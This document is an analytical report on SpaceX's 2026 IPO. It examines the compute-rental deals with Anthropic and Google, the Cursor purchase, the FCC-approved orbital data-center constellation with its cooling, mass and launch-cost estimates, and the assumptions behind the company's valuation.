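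SpaceX disclosed the price in its S-1 on May 20. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. The 35 months at the full rate total $43.75 billion, the basis for the figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June 3, SpaceX had added that the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs.

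SpaceX had also changed its description of how the agreements could end. In the May 20 wording, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, either party could end them on 90 days' notice, with no minimum period. In the June 3 version, neither party could give notice until the first three months had passed, so the earliest exit would be in about early November 2026. By then Anthropic would have paid the full fee for four months, or $5 billion, plus whatever it owed for May and June. Even at the full rate for all six months, the total would be $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the headline figure.

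Between those two versions, on May 28, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He described a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. In CNBC's *Elon Musk's social media comments on SpaceX-Anthropic deal raise transparency concerns*, Kolodny reported worries that he was disclosing important information that SpaceX had left out of the prospectus. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated the posts as a retreat from a three-year contract. Business Insider's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic* (2026) was more accurate. It found no contradiction with the S-1, which had disclosed the 90-day exit from the start.

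Musk's 180 days probably included the notice period, and he was probably describing the terms SpaceX published the following week, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. If the 90 days' notice came after the 180 days, both sides would have been kept in the deal until late January 2027, which matches neither version of the prospectus. If Musk was describing the later terms, his posts revealed a longer minimum commitment than investors could find in the May 20 filing, although most coverage took them as bad news for SpaceX.

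Musk also wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back. In a later post, he said the deal might end, or continue at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

On May 29, SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the Anthropic agreements as exhibits, which would have let investors read them. A company must file an ordinary business contract on which it is "substantially dependent". SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1 that SpaceX was not substantially dependent on the agreements, because it could easily find other customers for the capacity and because either side could end them on 90 days' notice.

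Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, objected that SpaceX could not treat the contract as central when selling its shares and as ordinary when deciding what to file. The fee of $15 billion a year equaled about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. SpaceX's legal argument may still be right, since losing a customer does little harm if another is ready to rent the computers. But an investor who accepts that argument should not treat the payments through 2029 as secure.

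### Google's deal and the October changes

SpaceX signed its contract with Google on June 5, two days after announcing the $135 share price and a week before trading began. According to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026), Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related components, with a reduced fee before October. The full-rate payments total $30.4 billion.

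Google had more protection than Anthropic, at least in the terms SpaceX disclosed. If SpaceX had not supplied all the chips by September 30, Google could leave after a one-month grace period, or keep the chips it had and pay proportionally less, Virginia Business reported. After December 31, either side could end the contract by giving 90 days' notice. If SpaceX delivered on time, Google was committed to paying the full rate for about six months, or $5.5 billion.

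In another article in its *SpaceX, Adding It Up* series, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated that the two customers together could owe at most about $9 billion under the disclosed terms. Adding Anthropic's first three months, which the estimate leaves out, raises the limit to about $13 billion, still less than a fifth of the $74 billion.

Google already owned SpaceX shares, and one of its executives, Donald Harrison, had sat on SpaceX's board since 2015. Google had a use for the chips, but it also stood to gain from a successful IPO, so its contract is slightly weaker evidence of demand than Anthropic's.

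When Anthropic published its own S-1 on October 26, it disclosed that it had expanded its arrangement with SpaceX between May and October by amending their agreements and signing new ones. It now expected to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029.

| | Anthropic, June 3 | Google, June 5 | Anthropic, October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 | Not stated |
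| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million | About $3.1 billion |
| Full fee starts | July 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 (expected) |
| End of term | May 2029 | June 2029 | During 2029 |
| Either side may first give notice | August 2026 | After December 31, 2026 | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
| Earliest exit by notice | November 2026 | End of March 2027 | April and end of May 2027 |
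| Full fee per GPU per hour | About $5.30 | About $11.50 | Unknown |

The new terms kept the 90-day exit but delayed it. If SpaceX delivers on schedule, Anthropic will owe about $12 billion for December through March alone. That commitment is much larger than the one in June, but only a tenth of the new maximum.

### The price of a chip

Google would pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,360 per GPU. At about 730 hours a month, that is roughly $11.50 an hour for each GPU, whether or not Google uses it.

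That looks expensive compared with late 2025, when specialist cloud companies typically charged about $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, and roughly $3 to $6 for one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The comparison is rough because prices vary with the size and length of a contract, and because the market had tightened by June. SpaceX mentioned a shortage of compute in its reply to the SEC.

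The fee also covers ordinary processors, memory and other components, and a working data center needs a building, electricity, cooling and staff. These probably don't explain a price two to four times as high, because cloud companies' hourly rates normally cover most of them too. More likely, Google was paying extra to get a huge number of chips within four months and to be able to give them up the following spring, when SpaceX might have to find another customer.

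Anthropic's experience supports that explanation. In an amended November filing, the company disclosed that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the suppliers, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, Amended*. But of the compute contracts Anthropic described, only the one with SpaceX allowed either side to leave on 90 days' notice.

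On the June terms, Anthropic was paying less than half as much per GPU as Google. The age of the equipment is probably one reason. The first Colossus contains H100 and H200 chips as well as newer ones, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX did not disclose which Nvidia chips Google would get.

### Compared with the rest of the company

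At the full June rates, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year and Google $11 billion, for a total of about $26 billion, which Fortune also reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That total is eight times the AI segment's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion and more than twice the Starlink segment's. Morningstar noted that Anthropic's payments alone would nearly match the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's launch and Starlink businesses combined.

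This changes the argument that rockets and Starlink pay for AI, because the AI segment would bring in a great deal of its own revenue if the customers stayed. It would still not cover its costs if it kept spending at the pace of early 2026, when its capital expenditure was $7.7 billion in one quarter, or about $31 billion a year. Running the data centers also costs money, and SpaceX had to build much of the capacity before customers paid the full fee for it.

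The $26 billion figure was not a forecast for 2026, because Google's full payments did not start until October. It is also a poor guide to revenue after the changes to Anthropic's contract. SpaceX's results since the listing show the actual revenue.

### Cursor

In April 2026, SpaceX also agreed to give Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, access to GPUs, but SpaceX was meant to receive most of the value from the deal. The two companies agreed to work together on AI models, including Grok, and SpaceX got an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion.

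Declining the option to buy Cursor would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion payment for services. After the IPO, SpaceX would have had to pay this in cash, but it could buy all of Cursor with new shares. At the IPO price, the $60 billion purchase would take about 444 million shares, or 3.4% of the total. SpaceX signed a merger agreement after listing and has since bought Cursor.

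SpaceX wanted Cursor for its data and its customers. Programmers who use the tool leave a record of what they asked for, which code they accepted and how they corrected the rest. SpaceX expected this record to improve Grok and Cursor to bring Grok to more software developers. Anthropic, by contrast, kept the rights to its own content, models and data, so SpaceX received little from Anthropic besides rent.

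The purchase is good evidence that SpaceX still wanted to compete in AI software, but much weaker evidence that Grok could win those customers by itself, because SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares for a product the customers were already using.

### Building models or renting out chips

Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against Enron before it collapsed, described the rentals as a pivot from building frontier models (the most capable AI systems) to a commodity rental business. Supporters thought the contracts proved that demand for SpaceX's AI business was real. Analysts told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic gave the IPO a well-known AI customer and made SpaceX credible as a cloud company. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal, and the analysts thought the coming prospectus explained the timing.

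The supporters have the better argument about demand. From August, Anthropic could have given notice to end its contract, but it instead agreed to spend about two and a half times as much each month. SpaceX had been public for months by then, so no IPO depended on that decision. But Anthropic was renting Nvidia chips that were already running or soon would be. Its contract shows that SpaceX can build data centers quickly and find tenants for them, not whether anyone wants Grok.

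Computer rentals belong under AI infrastructure, which made up only 9% of SpaceX's estimate of the AI market. Most of the rest was business software, where Anthropic and Google are competitors.

Chanos's word "commodity" fits the price poorly, because sellers of a commodity can't charge much more than the going rate, and SpaceX apparently did. The word may fit better in a few years. Google and Anthropic were both paying a high price because of a shortage of compute, and both were spending heavily to end it. Google could give notice at any time after December 31, 2026. Anthropic planned to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it became available, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic also intended to set up its own data centers.

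SpaceX seems to assume that the price will last. It expected revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion once it had 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. The June contracts work out at very roughly $34 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and $55 billion for Google. These estimates assume that Anthropic's chips all use about as much power as those in the first Colossus and that Google's need a fifth of a gigawatt. To earn that much, SpaceX would have to charge about what it charged during the 2026 shortage, on perhaps fifteen times as much capacity.

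SpaceX did not stop building models when it agreed to rent computers to Anthropic. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, and by June 3 it had added an assurance that it had enough capacity for both its own models and Anthropic. Large cloud companies also commonly rent computing to rivals. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic while developing Gemini.

SpaceX did have a lot of computing capacity to spare, though. On the same assumption about power, Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs would need about 440 megawatts, or more than 40% of the roughly 1,000 megawatts at the two Memphis sites. In the May 20 S-1, SpaceX called the deal a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". By June 3 it had changed this to "a portion of the compute capacity", which sounds less like a surplus.

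SpaceX was moving its training to Colossus II, whose newer chips suit the work better, and that left the older Colossus site free. But an AI company also needs compute for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Anthropic planned to use Colossus mainly for inference, because its subscribers wanted more than it could supply. If Grok had been attracting similar demand, SpaceX could have put the older chips to good use itself.

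The contracts are therefore fairly strong evidence that Grok's users needed much less compute in May 2026 than SpaceX had built. They are weaker evidence about Grok's later needs, since Musk had kept the right to take the capacity back. But by October, SpaceX had agreed to supply Anthropic with much more compute and had given up its right to cancel before early 2027. It was also adding chips quickly, so it may have expected to have enough for both Grok and Anthropic.

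SpaceX argued in the prospectus that more compute leads directly to better models and that the companies able to expand it fastest would lead in AI. By that argument, renting so much compute to Anthropic strengthened a competitor. SpaceX may have decided that $15 billion a year was worth it, which would be a reasonable choice with its AI segment losing more than $2 billion a quarter. It would also mean that SpaceX valued the money more than using the chips for Grok.

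### From the ground to orbit

SpaceX's published summary of the Anthropic agreements covers only Colossus and Colossus II, and its summary of the Google contract lists chips and related hardware. Neither mentions capacity in orbit. The contracts are not public, so they could contain an option on orbital capacity or a statement of interest in it. But SpaceX had a strong reason to announce any firm order for orbital computing before the IPO, and it announced none.

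In posts about the Anthropic deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX was now offering AI computing as a large-scale service and expected to expand it greatly, especially with orbital data centers, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. The rentals support one step in his argument for putting data centers in orbit, that AI companies want more compute than they can easily get on Earth. They also give SpaceX experience with large customers, who might later rent satellites from it.

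But Anthropic and Google were paying for compute they could use within weeks or months, while SpaceX did not expect to deploy its first AI satellites before 2028. A high price during a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of what customers will pay after two more years of building data centers on the ground, and it does not help estimate what computing in orbit will cost.

SpaceX's success in building data centers on Earth slightly weakens its case for putting them in orbit. The company argued that electricity would limit data centers on the ground, yet it had brought the first part of Colossus II online in 91 days and built a gas power plant that could run the whole site. The argument could still be right in the long term, because gas plants may not be able to keep up with AI's growth over decades. But each data center that SpaceX can build and power this way makes satellites less urgent for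 now.

By June, SpaceX could earn billions of dollars from AI by renting out computers, without launching anything. This makes it harder to claim that its valuation depends entirely on operations in orbit. The value of the rentals depended mainly on how long customers stayed and what they paid when they renewed.

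## What engineering and cost estimates say about data centers in orbit

AI chips can already run in orbit. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used the chip to train a small language model. SpaceX has the harder task of making a kilowatt of computing in orbit about as cheap as one on the ground, including launch costs, and then launching millions of kilowatts. Its filings contain enough figures to estimate how far it is from doing this.

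### How an orbital data center would work

A solar panel on the ground produces nothing at night and much less under clouds. A satellite can avoid both problems by flying in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles and stays at the same angle to the Sun all year because its plane turns by about one degree a day. If the orbit also follows the line between day and night (a "dawn-dusk" orbit), the satellite is in sunlight almost constantly.

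Solar arrays turn sunlight into electricity for the chips. The chips turn nearly all of it into heat, which radiators release into space. Lasers would carry users' requests to the chips. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would use lasers to connect to one another and to Starlink satellites, which would relay the data to ground stations. SpaceX wants to use radio mainly to control the satellites and as a backup.

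Scientific American reported that Musk showed the first detailed design of a prototype satellite, AI1, days before the IPO. An illustration accompanying *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) shows large solar arrays and a central radiator. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes the satellites as 70 to 75 meters across, wider than a Boeing 747.

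That size is plausible for a satellite that produces about 100 kilowatts. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter, so an array that converts a quarter of it to electricity yields 0.34 kilowatts per square meter. SpaceX would need almost 300 square meters of array to get 100 kilowatts, for example a strip 4 meters wide and 73 meters long.

An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a 100-kilowatt satellite could run about 78 chips. That is enough for inference with a large model. Training is harder because it uses far more chips, which constantly exchange data. Matching the 220,000 GPUs in the first Colossus would take about 2,800 satellites linked by laser. The first useful orbital data centers would therefore probably handle users' requests, while the training of new models would stay in Memphis.

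Half of the 998,240 satellites in the example layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) would not have constant sunlight. Their orbits would be tilted only about 30 degrees from the equator, so they would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, for up to 35 minutes at a time. To keep 100 kilowatts of chips running in the dark, each satellite would need about 58 kilowatt-hours of stored energy, or 290 kilograms of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Without the batteries, expensive chips would sit idle for up to a third of the time. SpaceX told the FCC that it would use different versions of the hardware in different orbits, so it may plan other work for these satellites.

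### The application and its opponents

SpaceX's January application covered altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometers. The company also asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines for launching satellites and the bond that an operator forfeits if it misses them. The FCC has these rules to stop companies from reserving radio frequencies they may never use.

Amazon, which is building its own satellite internet network, called the plan speculative and anticompetitive. SpaceX replied that it could hardly be both, but a speculative plan can still hinder rivals if the company holds permission for satellites it never launches. SpaceX had a better answer to the complaint about frequencies, saying it would send almost all its data by laser, which does not interfere with radio signals. It also denied wanting any orbit to itself.

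Astronomers raised objections that were harder to answer. The American Astronomical Society (2026) estimated that tens of thousands of sunlit satellites would be above the horizon everywhere on Earth for much of the night. SpaceX said it aimed to make each satellite no brighter than magnitude 7, about the limit of human eyesight. The astronomers replied that this target suits a modest number of satellites, that most of SpaceX's current satellites miss it, and that those at 1,000 kilometers should be fainter still.

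The satellites would cool themselves by emitting infrared radiation, and one that sheds 100 kilowatts this way would be bright to an infrared telescope whatever color it was painted. SpaceX could reduce the brightness somewhat by turning the edges of the radiators toward the ground, but could not eliminate it.

The two sides also argued about crowding. SpaceX calculated that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The astronomers compared this to telling drivers in the Indianapolis 500 not to worry about crashing because a few cars take up so little of the track. That is slightly unfair to SpaceX, which had counted a tube one kilometer wide around each entire orbit, not just the satellites themselves. But the volume of the tubes is still a poor measure of risk, because many of them cross. In SpaceX's layout, each layer of the 30-degree satellites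 contains 30 orbits that all intersect. (The sun-synchronous layers have one orbit each, which avoids this problem.)

A dead satellite cannot steer away from a collision. SpaceX reported that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive, and at that rate a million satellites would include about 100 dead ones. However, Starlink satellites fly low enough for the thin air to drag down a failed one within a few years, while half the AI satellites in the example layout would orbit at 946 to 1,002 kilometers, where an ordinary dead satellite stays up for centuries. An AI satellite's large panels would catch more air and bring it down sooner, but they would also make it a larger target.

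Scientific American quoted several experts who worried about failed satellites and collisions. Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a public catalog of objects in orbit, warned that even a tiny failure rate would leave a large number of "space mines". Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, noted that SpaceX had lowered the orbits of about 4,500 Starlink satellites to reduce the risk of collisions while seeking permission for far more satellites in higher orbits.

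Satellites that SpaceX disposes of properly could still pollute the atmosphere. If each one lasts five years, SpaceX would have to retire 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day, to maintain a constellation of a million. Most would presumably burn up in the atmosphere. The astronomers cited Murphy and colleagues (2023), who found metals from spacecraft in particles in the stratosphere. They also cited studies of possible effects on the climate and the ozone layer. SpaceX promised to launch in phases and study the effects as it went. A million satellites could only be launched in phases, so the astronomers read too much into the phases when they took them as an implicit admission that the dangers were real.

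On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind. It granted part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Szondy gives the approved altitudes as 500 to 1,002 kilometers, about a third of the range in the original application.

The FCC gave SpaceX generous deadlines. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reported that the company must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) noted that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million. Both accounts can be right, because when an operator misses a deadline, the FCC normally limits its authorization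 to the satellites it has already launched.

The FCC's approval removes a legal obstacle but is almost no evidence that the plan will work. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the astronomers were right about them. SpaceX also did not have to show that its satellites would be affordable, and it could miss its own 2028 target by about five years and still meet the first deadline.

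### Getting rid of the heat

Space is a vacuum, so a satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away and can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason. Articles in favor of orbital data centers often wrongly suggest that cooling is easy because space is cold. The common objection that the chips would overheat is also mistaken.

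The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat a surface radiates as εσT⁴ watts per square meter, where T is the surface's temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε is the emissivity, the ratio of the surface's radiation to that of a perfect radiator at the same temperature. At 330 K (57°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, one side of a panel radiates about 605 watts per square meter. A panel that radiates from both sides emits about 1.2 kilowatts per square meter, so a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 83 square meters of panel.

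The panel also absorbs heat. Infrared light from Earth would add very roughly 100 watts per square meter, raising the area needed to about 90 square meters. If the panel faced the Sun and its white coating absorbed a fifth of the light, the area would rise to about 120 square meters. In a dawn-dusk orbit, SpaceX can avoid most of the heat from sunlight by keeping the panel edge-on to the Sun.

Temperature matters even more, because the heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Before counting absorbed heat, a radiator at 300 K needs 121 square meters to shed 100 kilowatts, while one at 350 K needs 65. SpaceX therefore has a strong incentive to design chips that tolerate heat.

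So chips in orbit would not inevitably overheat. Even a 120-square-meter radiator would be less than half the area of the solar arrays. Space Insider estimated that 1,000 H100 chips giving off 700 kilowatts would need several hundred square meters of radiator, which agrees with the formula. It called this "a major structural and mass challenge" and said that SpaceX's filing did not explain how the company would solve it. The radiator also needs pipes or pumps that can spread heat across the panel for years without repairs, and SpaceX has to make all of this light enough.

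### How much has to go up

In its prospectus, SpaceX assumed that each metric ton of satellite would provide 100 kilowatts of computing. This leaves 10 kilograms per kilowatt for everything on board.

At 100 kilowatts per ton, SpaceX would have only 10 kilograms for each kilowatt. An ordinary Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, or nearly 13 kilograms per kilowatt, which is too much even without solar panels. Much of that weight is casing, fans and other parts a satellite wouldn't need. Space Insider puts modern solar arrays at about 300 watts per kilogram, so the arrays for 100 kilowatts would weigh 333 kilograms. If the radiator weighed 3 kilograms per square meter, an optimistic assumption, it would add another 250 kilograms. That would leave about 420 kilograms of the ton for the chips, lasers, thrusters, frame and any shielding. SpaceX might be able to fit them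 within that weight, though probably without large batteries.

SpaceX's existing satellites are heavier per kilowatt than the AI satellites it plans. In its study of orbital computing, Google used a Starlink satellite as its example, at about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. If the AI satellites had the same ratio, SpaceX would have to launch twice as much mass as it assumes.

SpaceX's long-term ambition is to add 100 gigawatts a year. That would take the 10,000 Starship flights a year that Musk predicted, or one every 53 minutes, if each flight carried 100 tons and the hardware weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, it would take 20,000 flights a year, or one every 26 minutes.

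A first orbital data center would be far less demanding. SpaceX would need 30 flights to launch the 3,000 tons required for 300 megawatts, about the capacity of the first Colossus. With 100 flights, it could match the roughly 1,000 megawatts it had at its two Memphis sites in May. SpaceX launched 165 rockets to orbit in 2025, so 100 flights would be ambitious for a new rocket but not absurd. An investor could reasonably expect SpaceX to have a working data center in orbit in the 2030s and still consider 100 gigawatts a year unrealistic.

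SpaceX's larger goal of launching 100 gigawatts of capacity a year also exceeds its license. If each satellite provides 100 kilowatts, SpaceX would use up its entire authorization of a million satellites in one year. If satellites last five years, total capacity at that launch rate would stop growing at 500 gigawatts, because later launches would only replace worn-out satellites.

SpaceX may run out of money for orbital data centers before it runs out of launch sites. Its AI spending through March 2026 came to very roughly $26 million per megawatt of capacity. Subtracting the industry benchmark for the building leaves about $14 million, most of it presumably for chips. At that price, the hardware for 100 gigawatts a year would cost $1.4 trillion annually, compared with the $86 billion the IPO raised.

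### The cost of a kilowatt

Launch prices strongly affect the cost of an orbital data center because SpaceX has to pay for every kilogram it launches. Early Falcon 9 flights cost about $2,700 per kilogram. At that price, a data center weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt would cost $27,000 per kilowatt to launch. SpaceX says Starship will eventually cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99% from a historical $18,500 per kilogram. That would bring it to $185 per kilogram, or $1,850 per kilowatt.

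| Launch price per kilogram | Basis for the price | Launch cost per kilowatt at 10 kg per kW | At 20 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | Early Falcon 9 | $27,000 | $54,000 |
| $1,000 | Space Insider's upper estimate for Starship in 2026 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $200 | Google's projection for the mid-2030s | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $185 | SpaceX's promised 99% cut | $1,850 | $3,700 |
| $100 | SpaceX's public target, according to Space Insider | $1,000 | $2,000 |

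The March draft put the cost of constructing a data center on the ground at about $12,300 per kilowatt for the industry and $2,700 for SpaceX. On these numbers, orbit looks cheap once Starship works as promised, because launch would replace constructing a building and cost less than a sixth of what the industry pays for construction.

Besides paying for the launch, SpaceX has to build the satellite's solar arrays, radiators, lasers and thrusters. If it could make them for $1,000 per kilogram, 10 kilograms would cost $10,000, several times the price of launching them. That figure excludes the chips, which SpaceX would also have to pay for in a data center on Earth. In orbit, it also has to test them against radiation and connect them to an unusual cooling system.

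Satellites also wear out sooner than buildings. A data center can last 20 years, and its owner can replace the chips every five years or so while keeping the building, power lines and cooling. The owner of an orbital data center has to replace the whole satellite along with its chips. A technician in Memphis can swap out a faulty part in minutes, but a satellite's owner has to work around the fault or write off the satellite.

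Sunlight is free in orbit, but even free electricity would save an AI company only a modest part of its total bill. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one kilowatt of equipment on the ground costs about $610 a year, or a little over $3,000 over five years. The chips probably cost at least $14,000 per kilowatt.

These figures give a rough break-even price. If a building costs the industry's $12,300 per kilowatt and lasts 20 years, five years of use account for about $3,100 of that cost. Five years of electricity cost another $3,100. To compete, SpaceX would have to build and launch a satellite, not counting its chips, for about $6,100 per kilowatt. Launch at $185 per kilogram would cost $1,850 per kilowatt, leaving about $4,300 to build the satellite, or around $430 per kilogram.

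Even if SpaceX got its satellites for free, launch would have to cost less than about $610 per kilogram. Financing costs slightly favor orbit because a building ties up money for longer, so at 8% interest the limit rises to about $745. The calculation leaves out staff, repairs and backup power, and a shortage of electricity could easily make power on the ground much more expensive. But it shows that SpaceX needs both a very cheap rocket and very cheap satellites. Orbit also has to compete with SpaceX's own data centers on the ground, which are apparently far cheaper to build than the industry's.

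Musk's stated reason for going to orbit, a shortage of electricity, is more persuasive than lower costs, because companies that can't get power on Earth at any reasonable price may pay extra for computing in space. That advantage would last only as long as the shortage on the ground.

### What other estimates assume

Google's researchers published a paper on their own plan, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. They proposed flying satellites that carry Google's AI chips in clusters of 81, each cluster one kilometer in radius. Keeping the satellites this close would make the laser links between them fast enough for their chips to work together. In SpaceX's example layout, neighboring satellites in a sun-synchronous orbit would be about 4 kilometers apart.

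The researchers concluded that data centers in orbit could become competitive at a launch price of about $200 per kilogram. At that price, launching a Starlink-like satellite costs roughly $800 per kilowatt per year when spread over five years. They compared this with the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that data centers on the ground spend on power each year. The comparison leaves out the cost of making the satellites, so low launch costs are necessary for orbit to be cheaper but not enough on their own.

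Google's researchers expected launch prices to reach $200 a kilogram in the mid-2030s if they kept falling by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. To stay on that curve, SpaceX would need about 180 Starship flights a year, which is demanding but far below 10,000. The estimate is also some years later than Musk's. Google owns SpaceX shares and hopes to build orbital data centers itself, so its later date is more telling than one from a disinterested party.

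A public calculator built by the aerospace engineer Andrew McCalip uses less favorable assumptions. In early 2026 it put the cost of one gigawatt in orbit at about $42 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground. At the other extreme, Starcloud argued in a 2024 white paper that a 40-megawatt data center would cost $8.2 million to power, cool and launch, against $167 million on Earth. The paper assumed everything would fit on one rocket costing $5 million. If that rocket carried 100 tons, the satellite would weigh 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt, a quarter of SpaceX's assumed figure.

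Space Insider instead calculated the launch cost per chip, using the weight of Nvidia's servers. It got about $74,000 per GPU on a Falcon 9, more than twice the price of an H100, and about $1,600 if launch prices fell to $100 per kilogram. It put Starship's current cost at $900 to $1,000 per kilogram, citing only "industry estimates". That estimate is at least reasonable, since a rocket that cost $100 million, carried 100 tons and flew once would come to $1,000 per kilogram.

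The calculation covers the servers but not the solar arrays, radiators or rest of the satellite, so the launch cost per GPU would be higher. For power, Space Insider described a satellite that spends 35% of each orbit in the dark, which is too pessimistic for a dawn-dusk orbit but about right for the 30-degree orbits that make up half of SpaceX's layout.

Radiation seems to be a smaller obstacle than launch costs. Google researchers tested one of the company's chips in a proton beam to simulate years of radiation in space. The memory was the most sensitive part, and it began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission. The chip survived much higher doses without permanent failure. Particles would still occasionally flip bits, which the researchers thought was probably acceptable for inference but needed more study for training, where one error can spoil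 a long calculation.

Google's result does not fully apply to SpaceX. Google planned for an altitude of 650 kilometers, and radiation is considerably stronger near 1,000 kilometers, where SpaceX's layout puts half its satellites. SpaceX also wants to design its own chips, which may tolerate radiation better or worse than Google's.

### Starship's record so far

By November 14, 2026, SpaceX had flown Starship 15 times, with ten successes and five failures. Starship first reached Earth orbit and deployed an operational payload on its 14th flight, on September 28, meeting the schedule SpaceX had given in June.

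Starship's 15th flight tested whether SpaceX could recover the whole rocket. It launched on November 13, and the booster malfunctioned and ended up in the water, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster malfunction thwarts double catch attempt* (2026). The upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, stayed up for most of a day. It then returned to the launch site, where the tower caught it in its mechanical arms, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

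The catch is the best evidence so far that Starship could become cheap to fly. SpaceX had already caught and reflown Starship boosters, and it has reflown Falcon 9 boosters for years, but nobody had caught the ship. The ship returns from orbit at about 28,000 kilometers an hour and has to survive the heat in good enough condition to fly again. SpaceX can now inspect one that has returned. Engineers spent months refurbishing each Space Shuttle between flights, and the Shuttle never became cheap.

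The launch price also has to fall a long way. To reach $185 per kilogram with 100 tons on board, SpaceX has to fly Starship for $18.5 million, including fuel, repairs and a share of the cost of the rocket. At its target of $100 per kilogram, each flight could cost only $10 million.

SpaceX flew Starship four times between May and November. Scientific American reported that the schedule in leaked company documents, which aimed for a crewed Moon landing in 2028, would require a launch every four and a half hours by that year. Even at that rate, about 1,950 flights a year, SpaceX could launch only about a fifth of the 100 gigawatts.

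### What a test flight could settle

Within weeks of launching a single AI1 satellite, SpaceX could learn whether the arrays and radiator unfold properly and whether the chips can run at full power without overheating. In the same period, astronomers could measure the satellite's brightness, and engineers could count memory errors and compare them with Google's proton-beam results. SpaceX could determine the satellite's weight per kilowatt, perhaps the most important number, by weighing the finished satellite before launch.

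Testing reliability takes longer and needs more satellites. If ten satellites all survived a year, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% a year, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1%, SpaceX would need about 300 satellites to survive a year with no failures. Even then, it would not know whether the satellites would last five years until most of that time had passed.

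The most useful test of launch costs is a second flight of the same ship. A price of $185 per kilogram becomes believable if SpaceX can relaunch a ship within days after little more than an inspection. If each ship needs months of repairs, the price might stay closer to $1,000 per kilogram, which is too high for orbital data centers to compete with those on the ground even if the satellites cost nothing.

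## What the valuation models assume

Analysts who had read the same prospectus valued SpaceX at from about $800 billion to $2.7 trillion around the time of its IPO. Much of the gap comes from the AI business, and only part of that involves satellites.

### Valuing a company that loses money

SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, so investors can't value it as a multiple of its profit. Many analysts use a discounted cash flow model instead. They forecast the cash the business will have left each year after expenses and investment, then reduce each amount because money received later is worth less and may never arrive. At a discount rate of 8%, $100 billion received in ten years is worth $46 billion today.

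Most models forecast about ten years in detail and assume steady growth after that. For a young company, most of the value comes from the distant years, so the result is very sensitive to the discount rate. Suppose a business will produce $100 billion of cash in year 11 and 4% more every year afterward. At a discount rate of 8.3%, that cash is worth about $1.05 trillion today. At 9.3%, it is worth about $775 billion, about a quarter less.

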